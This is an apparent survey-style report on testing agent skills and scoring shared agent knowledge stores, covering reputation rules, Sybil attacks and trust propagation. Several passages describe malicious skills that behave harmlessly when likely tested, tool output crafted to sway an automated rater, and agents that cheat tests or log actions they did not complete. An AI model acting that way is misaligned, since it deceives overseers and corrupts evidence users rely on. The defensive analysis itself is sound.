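A tester who relies on an agent's log also needs to know that the log is accurate. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes a two-way test for this. Before a run, a program records the state of a set of files or other objects. Afterwards it lists every change; call this list D. From the log it takes every irreversible action that someone approved and that the log records as completed; call this list S. The run passes only if

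D = S

when each item is reduced to an operation and its target. Every change needs a matching record, and every record needs a matching change. In the examples below, someone has approved one action on draft.txt.

| What happens | Change found (D) | Log (S) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes draft.txt as approved | Delete draft.txt | Delete draft.txt | Pass |
| It also deletes audit.txt without approval | Delete both | Delete draft.txt | Fail |
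| Someone forges a record of deleting audit.txt | Delete draft.txt | Delete both | Fail |
| The deletion fails, but the log records success | None | Delete draft.txt | Fail |
| The agent deletes audit.txt by mistake | Delete audit.txt | Delete draft.txt | Fail |
| The agent makes an approved edit but inserts malicious text | Edit draft.txt | Edit draft.txt | Pass |

The test misses the failure in the last row because it doesn't compare contents. It also misses an agent that reads a password and sends it through a channel the log doesn't cover, which is a serious gap because many malicious skills are designed to steal passwords. An outsider can also confuse the test by changing a file just before the agent starts or by acting on the same target as an approved action.

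Metere ran 27,000 simulations, some clean and some with one of the four failures that the test should catch, and the test was right every time. That mainly shows that the software applies the definition correctly, because Metere planted only failures that the definition covers. The simulated agents had instructions to make destructive changes, and the software approved every request, but their clean runs still passed. The test's result therefore depends heavily on who approves what.

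Metere suggests labelling a skill "tested" if it passes every round of such a trial. The label would apply only to the version with the tested hash, and could later reduce how often an agent has to ask for approval. But the experiments tested the approval system and its log, and no published skill went through the trial.

### Whether contributed skills help

The evidence that good skills help is fairly strong. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness (the software that lets a model use tools and files) on 87 tasks from eight fields. Selected skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, which models already know well.

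These averages probably overstate the effect of a typical skill, because the skills had been selected for quality and the team rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Even so, agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some skills prescribed a complicated procedure when a simpler one would have worked, or had the agent use a tool it couldn't debug.

Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills before attempting the tasks. On the three combinations tested, the success rate was 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. Some of the skills contained errors stated confidently, and sometimes the agent never found the skill it had written. The result is a warning for stores that accept agents' work, but a contributor who writes down a fix after finding it has better evidence than these agents had.

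For skills from public marketplaces, the best evidence comes from Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*. They took the 23 SkillsBench tasks that come with a single skill and had a model pick the most relevant alternatives from 37,596 marketplace skills with at least 100 downloads each. The agents attempted each task three times, which makes 69 runs per cell. Converted from percentages to successful runs, the results were:

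| Model and harness | No skill | SkillsBench's own skill | Top marketplace choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 25 | 34 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw | 20 | 31 | 28 |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 12 | 13 | 10 |
| Total of 207 runs | 57 | 78 | 67 |

The marketplace skills produced roughly half the gain of SkillsBench's own skills, and the weakest model did slightly worse with them than with no skills. With so few tasks, some of these differences could be due to chance. Newer models have since overtaken all three models tested, and their gains may differ.

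A skill's benefit also depends on the model and harness using it. In a larger test on all 87 tasks, Cheng and colleagues found that on 32 of them the same skills helped some combinations of model and harness and hurt others. On a task about scheduling exams, DeepSeek in Codex succeeded in all three runs without skills. With the skills, it tried the recommended mathematical method and ran out of time in all three runs, while GPT-5.5 succeeded every time with the same skills.

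*Signal or Noise?* (Yang and Fan, 2026) tested 31 public web-development skills on 1,000 tasks and similarly found that the skills' rankings for one model were a poor guide to their value for another. An attestation that a skill works is therefore of little use unless it names the model, the harness and the kind of project.

### What a sandbox run can miss

Attackers can write skills that do nothing harmful when someone is likely to be testing them. Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills in their study, one of which downloaded its second part only under conditions such as administrator access, a computer name typical of a live business system, or a time outside office hours. Repeating the same run 299 times would not reveal an attack that waits for a date in March. A tester can change the clock, the computer's name, its apparent location and the type of account, but first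 has to guess which of them matters. Reading the code can help identify the condition, unless the check runs on the attacker's server.

Non-malicious skills can also contain parts that a test never reaches. *Skill Coverage* (2026) measures how much of a skill's documented behaviour an agent uses during a task, because an agent can succeed using only part of the skill. For example, a payment skill may pass a test that never uses its refund instructions.

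Some advice can't be run. A Blueprint on Stack Overflow for Agents might recommend a design whose benefits appear only after a year of growth. Li's survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) lists direct checks for skills made of code, such as unit tests and trial runs, but only indirect checks for lessons in ordinary language. A store can test any specific claim within a design, such as the number of requests the design handles per second, and should label the rest as reviewed but not run.

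Other entries depend on an environment that the tester can't rebuild, such as a company's private database or an outside service. In the Stripe test, the tester would probably use a stand-in server that returns 200 with an error in the body. This would show that the corrected program handles such a reply, but not that Stripe ever sends one, because the tester built the server from the contributor's claim. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) also names assumptions about the skill author's computer as one reason public skills fail elsewhere.

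Finally, testing every version takes a lot of computing. The main SkillsBench results required 9,396 runs, because each of 87 tasks was run three times with skills and three times without, on 18 combinations of model and harness. On that plan, even testing one skill with five models and two harnesses would take 60 runs, or ten hours of computing if each run lasted ten minutes. The store would need to repeat the test whenever the skill, a model or a library changed. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skills on GitHub, found that authors often refine and extend their skills but that verification remains underdeveloped.

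A store that can't run every test should still check each new version for harm, since an attacker can hide an attack in a one-line update. It can retest usefulness less often, starting with the skills that most agents use.

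## Scoring and ranking solutions by reports from use

An entry that passed its tests can still fail on other people's computers, with models and library versions that no tester tried. If the agents that use it report what happened, a store can turn their reports into a score and use it to decide which entries other agents see first.

In its launch post for *cq*, Mozilla.ai writes, "Knowledge earns trust through use, not authority." How much trust an entry deserves after some use depends on how the store combines the reports and how much an agent knows when it reports a success.

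### How cq scores a knowledge unit

cq gives every new unit a confidence of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to its command-line guide, *CLI*, a confirmation then "boosts confidence by 10%" and a flag "reduces confidence by 15%". This could mean a tenth of the current score or a fixed step of 0.1. An outside developer's note on an early version, also titled *cq*, gives the steps as +0.1 and −0.15, so fixed steps are more likely. If so, a new unit reaches the top of the scale after five confirmations.

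With these steps, two flags cancel three confirmations. A unit's confidence therefore tends to rise towards 1 if it works in more than 60% of reported uses, and to fall towards 0 if it works less often. So a unit with a confidence of 0.9 may work much less than 90% of the time.

The score also doesn't reflect the amount of evidence. A unit with five confirmations followed by two flags has a confidence of 0.7, the same as a unit with 500 confirmations followed by two flags. cq stores the number of confirmations separately, but an agent that looks only at the confidence will miss the difference.

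Users can also flag a unit as a duplicate, and *CLI* lists no separate penalty for this. A correct unit's confidence could therefore fall just because someone else had already written the same thing.

Mozilla.ai plans to take into account who confirms a unit. In Wilson's design, three confirmations from three organisations can count for more than 800 from two. *Architecture* adds that cq records the model family of each confirming agent and shows the breakdown to agents that retrieve the unit. But the steps in *CLI* add the same amount for every confirmation, whoever sends it.

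In Wilson's sample unit, confidence begins to fall after 90 days without a confirmation, at a rate Wilson does not specify. The sample is a pitfall, a kind of unit that *Architecture* describes as permanent knowledge. Confidence in a warning about a rare problem could therefore fall while the warning is still true, because nobody has run into the problem for three months.

All of this still needs to be tested on contributions from strangers, because the public commons so far holds only Mozilla.ai's own units, according to cq's *Introduction*.

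A unit's confidence is also different from its place in the search results. The early version of cq scored each unit by dividing the number of tags it shared with the agent's query by the number of distinct tags across the two. The sample Stripe unit has the tags "api", "payments" and "error-handling". For a query with the tags "api", "payments" and "stripe", it shares two of four distinct tags and scores 0.5. If its contributor had chosen "stripe" instead of "error-handling", the same advice would have scored 1.

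cq's guide for programmers, *Go SDK*, describes the current order as most relevant first and does not mention confidence. An agent should therefore check the confidence of the top result instead of assuming that the store has already taken it into account.

### Rewarding the people who check

Any scoring rule needs reports, but writing a report takes effort and mostly benefits others. Stack Overflow for Agents therefore awards reputation for verifying posts, not for writing them. The site keeps users' reports with the post, along with votes and replies. It aims to show where users agree and lets readers decide what fits their own case, instead of declaring one answer correct.

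Keeping the individual reports preserves information that a single score loses. If a fix works with version 4 of a library but fails with version 5, half the reports may be good and half bad. The fix would then get a mediocre score, even though the reports would show that it works reliably with version 4.

The reward could also encourage hasty verification, because an agent can write a plausible report in seconds without running anything. A store could wait to award reputation until later reports agree, but then a contributor would gain most by repeating the majority view. A safer option would be to reward reports that include evidence, such as a test that failed before the fix and passed after it.

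### Cairn's scoring rule

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful rule. The paper's service, Cairn, lets agents look up the reputation of a tool, a data source or another agent before using it, and rate it afterwards. The same arithmetic would work for knowledge units and skills.

Cairn estimates an entry's success rate with a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible rate is. The curve's shape depends on two numbers, α for good evidence and β for bad. Both start at 1, which makes every rate equally plausible. This method keeps an entry with one success in one use from outranking an entry with 95 successes in 100, which would happen if the score were just the share of good reports. Jøsang and Ismail proposed this kind of reputation score in 2002.

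Each report has a score s, from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless), and a weight w. The rater normally chooses a weight of 1 after using something directly and 0.5 after only inspecting it. When a report arrives t days after the previous one, Cairn first reduces the old evidence, which halves every three days:

α ← 1 + (α − 1) × 2^(−t/3)

β ← 1 + (β − 1) × 2^(−t/3)

It then adds the new report:

α ← α + ws

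β ← β + w(1 − s)

When someone requests the score, Cairn applies the same decay up to the present. It then calculates the average m, the amount of evidence n and the confidence c:

m = α / (α + β)

n = (α − 1) + (β − 1)

c = n / (n + k)

score = c × m + (1 − c) × 0.5

The last line pulls the score towards 0.5 when there is little evidence, an adjustment that statisticians call shrinkage. The constant k controls its strength, and the live service uses k = 3.

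After one completely bad report on a new entry, α is 1 and β is 2, so m is 1/3. With one report's worth of evidence, c is 1/4. The score is 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 0.5, or 0.458. If a new entry instead gets five perfect reports on the same day, α is 6, m is 6/7 and c is 5/8, so the score is 0.723.

The next table compares this rule with cq's fixed steps. In the table, all reports arrive on the same day, carry full weight and are either perfect or completely bad.

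| Reports | cq's confidence | Cairn's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| One bad | 0.35 | 0.458 |
| Five good | 1.00 | 0.723 |
| Five good, then two bad | 0.70 | 0.617 |
| 50 good, then two bad | 0.70 | 0.920 |

A single angry or mistaken user can do much less damage under Cairn's rule than under cq's. Two failures after 50 successes lower Cairn's score only slightly, but they lower cq's score as much as they would after five successes. Cairn also reports its confidence, c, with the score, so an agent can tell an untested entry (a score of 0.5 with a confidence of 0) from one that many users found mediocre.

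### How fast a score should fade

An entry with five perfect reports loses its good score quickly if no more arrive:

| Days since the five reports | Cairn's score | Confidence c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.723 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.626 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.557 | 0.29 |
| 14 | 0.503 | 0.06 |

By default, Cairn recommends only entries with a confidence of at least 0.3. This entry would drop out of the recommendations after six days without a report, but an agent that asked for it by name would still get its score.

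Under this rule, a high score requires constant use as well as good results. An entry that receives ten perfect, evenly spaced reports a day settles at about 0.95. With one perfect report a day, it never exceeds about 0.72. With one a week, its confidence peaks at 0.294, just below the threshold, so Cairn would never recommend the entry with default settings.

A half-life of three days makes sense for an online service, which can break within days. It is much too short for a fact about a fixed release of a library, which cannot change. It would also hide the notes on uncommon problems that are often most useful in a shared store. With a half-life of 90 days, the entry with one good report a week would reach about 0.89. However, scores would also react more slowly when something breaks, so a store should set the half-life according to how quickly the subject changes.

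Agents also need up-to-date scores. Cairn saves a score only when a new report arrives, so an agent that keeps an old copy sees no change for days and then a sudden drop. Chard and colleagues advise agents to treat a score as a reading taken at a certain time and to request it again before acting.

### What happened in Cairn's simulations

Chard and colleagues tested the rule on simulated agents that chose a peer, gave it a task and rated the result. Some agents were honest. Others always gave wrong answers, rated every peer 0, praised only their friends, or behaved well for a while and then badly. The team ran each simulation 100 times with k = 5. The live service uses k = 3, and the higher value makes scores move away from 0.5 more slowly.

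For agents that made honest mistakes at a fixed rate, the final scores differed from their true accuracy by only 0.017 on average, so an agent with a score of 0.8 succeeded in roughly 80% of its tasks. Scores become this accurate only after many reports, since five perfect ones give only 0.723 in the live service. Within the length of the simulation, the rule also caught 95% of the agents that turned bad, and it caught the rest in longer runs.

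Dishonest raters had little effect while they were in the minority, because honest reports outnumbered theirs. As the share of agents rating every peer 0 approached half, the system began to condemn nearly all the honest agents. Groups that praised their own members also escaped detection once they formed a majority. The failure was sudden, so a store's operators might get little warning before its scores became useless. The scoring method counts reports without checking whether a majority comes from real users or from one person's fake accounts.

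Another simulation compared ways of choosing a peer. It used F1 to measure how well the scores identified liars. F1 combines the share of liars caught with the share of accusations that were correct, and equals 1 when both are 100%.

| How agents chose a peer | F1 for detecting liars |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| More often if the score was higher | 0.94 |
| Only if the score was at least 0.5 and the confidence at least 0.2 | 0.07 |

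The strictest method almost destroyed the detection of liars, although it looks the safest for each agent. Once agents stopped using low-rated peers, nobody produced the further reports needed to show that those peers were lying. Their old ratings then faded, which removed the evidence against them. The low F1 means that the ratings in the store no longer distinguished liars from peers with little evidence about them. It does not mean that agents kept falling for liars, since the filter steered them away from peers with bad ratings.

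The same filter would exclude new entries if a store applied it literally, because a new entry has a confidence of zero and can't gain any until someone uses it. A store therefore needs to run some trials of new and low-rated entries. For skills, it makes sense to run these trials in a sandbox, where a bad entry harms nobody, and to count the results as reports.

### Why warnings are harder to find

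An agent can find relevant reports in Cairn by describing its task. Cairn then searches the written explanations in earlier reports for similar text. Chard and colleagues tested this on 933 real reports about 218 tools and data sources. They used the task recorded in each report as a query and left that report's own explanation out of the search. In 65% of the 894 queries, the tool or source that the agent had used appeared among the first five results.

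The share was 34% for those with mostly negative reports, compared with 72% for the others. People and agents who describe a success tend to mention the task, so their text resembles the next agent's query, while those who describe a failure write about error messages and missing replies. An agent that searches for "convert a PDF to text" may therefore never see a report that one converter loses every second page.

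An agent must not conclude that a tool is safe because a search returned no complaints. If it finds a tool elsewhere, it should look the tool up by name, since Cairn always returns the score for such a lookup. Stores could reduce the problem by giving every report a separate field for the task and searching that field, so that complaints and praise would match the same queries.

### What a success report proves

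An agent that reports success can usually tell that it followed the advice and that its task went well, but it can seldom tell whether the advice was the reason.

Take an entry that is equally likely to have no effect or to help as much as the skills in SkillsBench, which raised agents' average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. After one success, the chance that it helps rises from 50% to

0.505 / (0.505 + 0.339) = 60%

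After five successes on separate tasks, the chance that the entry is helpful is 88%. For a stronger agent that solves 90% of its tasks without the entry and would solve 95% with a helpful one, five successes raise that chance to only 57%. Success reports become weaker evidence as models improve, because the agent would probably have succeeded anyway.

Failures are more informative when the agent is stronger. For the stronger agent, one failure lowers the chance that the entry helps from 50% to 33%, and it takes almost 13 successes to offset that. A store that counts successes and failures equally therefore underweights some of its best evidence, and the search results make those failures harder to find.

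Many reports also come too early. The rule in the Stripe example matters only when Stripe receives too many requests at once. An agent that follows a wrong version of the rule may see its tests pass and confirm the unit the same afternoon. The shop discovers the mistake during a busy sale in December, and by then no agent connects it with a unit from the spring.

Automatic reporting makes this more likely. Cairn offers an add-on for the coding agent Claude Code that has a small model read each tool call and an excerpt of its result, then submit a rating. This produces many reports at little cost, but the small model can judge only whether the result looks right at that moment. A tool's output could also contain text meant to influence the rating. Cairn instructs the model to score such attempts 0, which works only if the model recognises them.

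A good outcome is also weak evidence that every statement in an entry is correct. An entry might correctly advise agents to read the body of Stripe's reply but wrongly advise them to retry after one second. If the first piece of advice solves the problem, a confirmation raises the standing of both.

*When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) found that false statements stored with a team's correct answer gained credibility from that answer and misled later teams more often than the same claims made directly. Agents resisted the false statements better on questions they could work out for themselves. The main tests used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, so stronger agents may be harder to mislead. Even so, a store should have users specify which statement they tested and attach the confirmation only to that statement.

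Some agents may report solving a task they did not solve. An agent that cheats to make a test pass could easily confirm an entry that did nothing.

A store should record exactly which model sent each report, so that it can discount reports from a model that turns out to be unreliable. The model family, which cq records, may be too broad because models in one family can behave differently.

Cairn's weight could help separate strong reports from weak ones, but the rater chooses it, and a careless rater can give every report full weight. The store could set the weight itself according to the evidence:

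| What the agent can show | What it supports |
|---|---|
| It retrieved the entry and its task ended well | The entry did no obvious harm |
| A test failed before the fix and passed afterwards | The fix, or something else the agent changed, solved the problem |
| The same task failed without the entry and succeeded with it, over several runs | The entry helped this model with this task |
| The fix was still working weeks later | The fix had no early failure that the user noticed |

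Few agents will produce the stronger kinds of evidence during ordinary work, because producing it takes extra runs or time. But a handful of reports with such evidence could still be worth more than hundreds of confirmations of the first kind.

### Votes, downloads and stars

Popularity is the easiest signal to collect. It shows what people chose, which can reflect a catchy name, an early start or a high rank in an earlier list. An entry near the top gets more downloads because more people see it, and those downloads help keep it there.

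Programmers' votes were a poor guide to security even before AI agents began sharing solutions. In *How Reliable Is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019), Chen, Fischer and colleagues compared 785 secure answers on the human Stack Overflow with 644 insecure ones. The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones, and 34% of the posts by highly reputable users were insecure. Older answers have had more time to collect votes, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a higher score did not indicate a more secure answer. Most voters could see that the code ran, but insecure code often runs without errors.

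On Moltbook, a social network for agents, Chard and colleagues similarly found almost no correlation between the points an agent had collected, called karma, and the average rating a model gave its comments (r = 0.02). The model, Gemma-4-31B, rated three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters. Median karma was 117 among the worst-rated agents and 116 among the best-rated.

A second model rated 3,306 of the comments, and its ratings largely agreed with the first model's (r = 0.85), so the ratings were not just noise. But both were language models and may share the same biases. The comments were also ordinary conversation, and nobody could test most of them.

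Download counts are weak evidence about most skills on ClawHub because the counts are so small. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (Hu, Shang and Zhang, 2026) covers 26,502 skills collected up to 18 March 2026. Most had between 30 and 60 downloads, and fewer than 10% had more than 1,000. A few dozen automated downloads could therefore move a skill past thousands of others.

In Pandey and colleagues' study, popular skills looked safer on ClawHub but not on skillsmp. A store could reasonably use download counts to decide which skills to examine first, since a fault in a popular skill affects more people. It should not treat a high count as evidence that somebody has examined the skill.

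The number of skills an author has published is no better a guide to reputation. Hu and colleagues looked at the 15 authors with the most skills that ClawHub labelled risky. Those with more skills overall also had more risky ones, as one would expect if every skill has some chance of being labelled risky. Many of these authors were companies with no apparent bad intent, whose skills did inherently risky things such as running commands. A contributor's reputation should therefore depend on the share of their entries that turned out well, with shrinkage for those who have published only a few.

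### The trouble with one combined score

Stores have several kinds of evidence about an entry, and it is tempting to add them up. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, gives an exact formula. The paper's tool, SkillFortify, rates four signals from 0 to 1:

- provenance (P), which depends on who published the skill and whether they signed it
- behaviour (B), the result of a scan of the skill's code and settings
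- community (C), which covers usage, age, reviews and reported problems
- history (H), the skill's record of past security problems

The default score is

0.3P + 0.3B + 0.2C + 0.2H

SkillFortify then assigns a level: "unsigned" below 0.25, "signed" from 0.25, "community verified" from 0.5 and "formally verified" from 0.75. Applying the formula to four imaginary skills gives odd results:

| Skill | P | B | C | H | Score | Level |
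|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned and anonymous, otherwise perfect | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | Community verified |
| Critical violation found, otherwise perfect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | Community verified |
| Brand new, unsigned and anonymous, clean scan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Community verified |
| Brand new, fully verified publisher, clean scan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | Formally verified |

An unsigned skill from an anonymous author ends up as "community verified", one level above "signed". So does a skill in which the scan found a critical violation, although Bhardwaj describes "community verified" skills as ones that pass basic analysis. If an empty record counts as a clean history, a skill that nobody has ever used can also reach this level. Bhardwaj suggests that a company might require "community verified" for its live systems, but such a company would admit all of these skills.

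SkillFortify's full report lists the scan's findings separately, so a careful user would still see the violation, but an agent that checks only the level would miss it.

Changing the weights would not solve the problem, because in any weighted sum a good result on one signal can make up for a bad result on another. Popularity should never make up for a critical violation. Bhardwaj proves that new positive evidence can't lower a skill's score, which gives authors a reason to improve their skills. But the proof does not show whether the score separates safe skills from dangerous ones.

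Bhardwaj uses a stricter rule for dependencies, the other skills that a skill needs to work. SkillFortify multiplies a skill's own score by the lowest score among its dependencies. A skill with a score of 0.9 that depends on two others, rated 0.8 and 0.5, gets 0.45 and drops to "signed". One weak dependency can therefore lower an excellent skill's score by more than 0.3, the most that a weak signal about the skill itself can lower it.

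The formula also halves a skill's score about every 69 days if its author does not update it. The author can restore the score by publishing an update, after which SkillFortify evaluates all four signals again, whereas under cq's and Cairn's rules other people's reports keep a score high. An author could therefore stay near the top by making a trivial change every month, while a finished skill that needs no changes would fall behind. Each needless update also gives users another version to check.

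A store can avoid most of these problems by using some signals to exclude entries and others to rank them. It would exclude any entry with a critical violation, however popular, and any unsigned entry if the user requires a known publisher. It would then rank the remaining entries by how relevant they are and how well they have worked. Each result would show the number of reports, their age and the models that sent them.

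## Protecting scores from fake accounts, collusion and copied errors

If a store ranks entries by how many users they worked for, a dishonest contributor has a reason to invent users. Under Cairn's rule for combining reports, five perfect reports from honest users give an entry a score of 0.723. An attacker who opens 20 accounts and sends one perfect report from each gives an entry a score of 0.895. Researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many to outvote others.

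Scores can also mislead without any fake accounts. Real companies can agree to praise each other's entries, and honest agents can confirm the same mistake because they run on the same model.

### Why a store can't simply test for fake accounts

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), asked how a computer on a network could tell whether two accounts belong to two different parties if no trusted authority vouches for them. It could give both accounts a task that one party couldn't do twice at the same time, such as solving a hard puzzle within a minute. It could also let existing members vouch for new ones. Douceur proved that both methods have limits:

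- An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest user can pass as 50 users.
- If the store tests accounts at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer for each test and open any number of accounts.
- If the store accepts anyone whom three members vouch for, three attackers can vouch for any number of fakes.
- If members test newcomers at different times, one attacker with an ordinary computer can win over a different group of members each time. With 90 honest members and three vouchers per account, the attacker can open 30 accounts.

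Douceur concluded that large networks can't prevent Sybil attacks without some central authority. A store that accepts GitHub logins is implicitly using GitHub as that authority. Douceur warned about such indirect reliance because the outside service may change its rules for unrelated reasons.

cq's decentralised identifiers do not solve the problem by themselves, since anyone can create as many as they like. The protection has to come from the organisations that issue the credentials attached to them.

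### Why newcomers start with little trust

People can also escape a bad reputation when new accounts are easy to open. Under Cairn's rule, three completely bad reports lower a new contributor's score to 0.35, but the contributor can get back to 0.5 by opening another account.

Friedman and Resnick studied this in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), using a game in which players meet a random partner each round and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets one point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets two points and the other player loses one. If both cheat, neither gets anything.

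If everyone trusts newcomers, a player can cheat in every round and return under a new name. Established players can prevent this by cheating each newcomer once. A player who cheats and returns under a new name then gains one extra point now but ends up two points worse off in the next round, because they lose a point instead of gaining one.

Honest newcomers bear this penalty too. Friedman and Resnick proved that if a few players are malicious or make occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than one that penalizes newcomers. A store therefore has to rank an unknown developer's correct fix below established entries for a while, or attackers will keep coming back under new names.

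They also proposed avoiding most of that loss by having an authority give each person exactly one pseudonym per community, unconnected to their real name. People could stay anonymous but couldn't start again under a new one. Someone would still have to check that each applicant is a different person, and a contributor whose reputation suffered unfairly would have to keep that pseudonym.

### Calculating trust from one user's viewpoint

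Some scoring rules look only at the pattern of who trusts whom. These rules are called symmetric because swapping two users' names just swaps their scores. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric rule can stop attackers from improving their rank with fake accounts. Roughly, an attacker could build a fake copy of the whole network, and the rule would give the copy the same scores as the original. Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), state a stronger version in which the attacker needs only one extra account.

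A rule can avoid this result by starting from someone the user already trusts. EigenTrust, an algorithm for file-sharing networks, starts from a few members whom the network's operators choose in advance (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*).

Suppose four contributors have tried each other's entries. Ada and Ben are honest, Mal is an attacker, and Sid is Mal's second account. The calculation has four steps:

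1. Subtract each person's bad experiences with another from the good ones, and replace negative results with zero. Ada has 8 for Ben and 2 for Mal, whose first entries were useful. Ben has 5 for Ada. Mal and Sid each claim 1,000 for the other.
2. Divide by each person's total. Ada now gives 0.8 of her trust to Ben and 0.2 to Mal. Everyone else gives all their trust to one person, so Mal's claim of 1,000 counts no more than Ben's 5.
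3. Give all the trust at the start to a chosen member, here Ada.
4. In each round, everyone passes on 80% of their trust in these proportions, and the other 20% goes back to Ada. Repeat until the numbers stop changing.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Mal | 0 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Sid | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

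Without the 20% that returns to Ada, Mal and Sid would end up with all of her trust. A fifth of it would go to Mal each time she passed it on, and Mal and Sid would never give any back.

EigenTrust shows every user the same scores. Personalised PageRank, a variant of the method Google used to rank web pages, does the same calculation separately for each user, starting from that user. The next table shows the final scores for different starting points.

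| | Everyone equally | Ada | Ben | Mal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's score | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Ben's score | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Mal's score | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Sid's score | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

The two fake friends rank first when the calculation starts from everyone equally, which makes the rule symmetric, but last when it starts from Ada or Ben. Mal's own results still favour Mal, but no honest user relies on them.

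Sid still helps Mal. If Mal praised nobody, EigenTrust would send Mal's trust back to Ada, and Mal would have a score of 0.09. With Sid's help, Mal gets 0.18, and their combined score is 0.33, more than Ben's 0.26. A store that used these scores to weigh reports would let Mal and Sid outvote Ben, even from Ada's viewpoint. More fake accounts wouldn't raise their total, because all of it comes from Ada's trust in Mal. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, likewise note that attackers can exploit personalised PageRank with a single extra account.

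Maximum flow, a stricter rule, treats each link as a pipe with limited capacity, so Mal's score can't exceed what Ada's link to Mal allows. But as Stannat and colleagues point out, each of Mal's fake accounts can have a score that high, so a thousand of them could collect a thousand times as much help from others. A store that used this rule to count votes would have to make all the accounts behind a link share its capacity. PathRank, another stricter rule, uses only the best single path from the user to each contributor. Loiseau lists it as a rule under which fake accounts don't raise an attacker's score or rank. But it ignores how many people vouch for someone.

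Kamvar and colleagues found in simulations that EigenTrust still greatly reduced bad downloads when up to 70% of members colluded. Cairn's scores failed when dishonest raters approached half of all raters. EigenTrust did better because it started with members known to be honest, and it would lose that advantage if an attacker became one of them. New users also have no experiences to start from, so a store would have to start with someone else, such as the reviewers at their company.

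### Counting organisations instead of accounts

A simpler defence is to count all the reports from one organisation as a single report. This lowers the score of the attacker's entry from 0.895 to 0.542. The honest entry keeps its score of 0.723 if its five reports came from five organisations.

The attacker can respond by inventing organisations. We assume in the table that each fake organisation sends one perfect report about the attacker's entry. In the last column, each also sends one completely bad report about the honest entry.

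| False organisations | Attacker's entry | Honest entry, left alone | Honest entry, also marked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.542 | 0.723 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.723 | 0.617 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.723 | 0.573 |
| 5 | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 0.750 | 0.723 | 0.470 |

If the attacker only praises their own entry, they need five fake organisations to draw level with the honest entry and six to overtake it. If they also mark down the honest entry, three are enough. A store that accepted every web domain as an organisation would offer little protection, because domains are cheap.

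Honest users also lose out, because five colleagues who tested a fix on five different projects would count as one, and their entry's score would drop to 0.542. The store must also decide how to treat people who have no organisation. Counting each of them separately lets attackers pose as individuals, but ignoring them loses many useful reports.

Counting organisations doesn't prevent collusion between real ones. A payment company could ask three business partners to praise its entry and criticise a rival's, and all of them would pass an identity check.

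### Fees, deposits and waiting periods

Charging for accounts makes fake ones more expensive. At $20 each, three fake organisations would cost $60, which is trivial for criminals like those behind ClawHavoc but could deter a student with one fix to share. Friedman and Resnick likewise object that entry fees exclude people who expect to gain little.

Jonathan Traupman, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes a related approach that makes users spend computing time or solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software) when they register. This can slow down someone who wants hundreds of accounts, but hardly affects someone who needs only three. Today's AI agents can probably solve many CAPTCHAs too.

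With staking, contributors put down a deposit and lose it if their contribution turns out to be bad. An attacker still profits if the expected gain is larger than the deposit multiplied by the chance of losing it. Suppose a company expects $5,000 in extra sales from a misleading unit. If it has to deposit $1,000 and has a 50% chance of being caught, its expected loss is only $500.

Wilson calls this the "pay to pollute" risk and gives the example of a company pushing the advice "Always use our API". In cq's design, deposits would therefore count for less than independent confirmations and human review. An honest contributor could also lose a deposit if Stripe changed its replies, so somebody would have to judge whether each error was the contributor's fault.

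Wilson also suggests making it easy to confirm existing knowledge but hard to add new claims. This would discourage junk, but it would still be easy to make fake confirmations, which a Sybil attacker needs. It would be safer to keep confirming easy for everyone but give little weight to confirmations from accounts without a track record.

Waiting periods limit what new accounts can do. In Wilson's plan, experienced contributors would review units for their organisation's store, and only trusted reviewers would decide what enters the public commons. Even a new contributor with expert knowledge would have to wait before reviewing anything. Attackers can get around the wait by opening accounts months before they need them.

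### Unusual activity and contributors who turn hostile

According to *Architecture*, cq's design flags any contributor who submits a disproportionate number of units. But the most active contributor on a subject may be the person who knows the most about it. An engineer at Stripe, for example, might write half the useful units about Stripe. Attackers can also avoid the flag by spreading their work over many accounts, as FakeGit's operators did.

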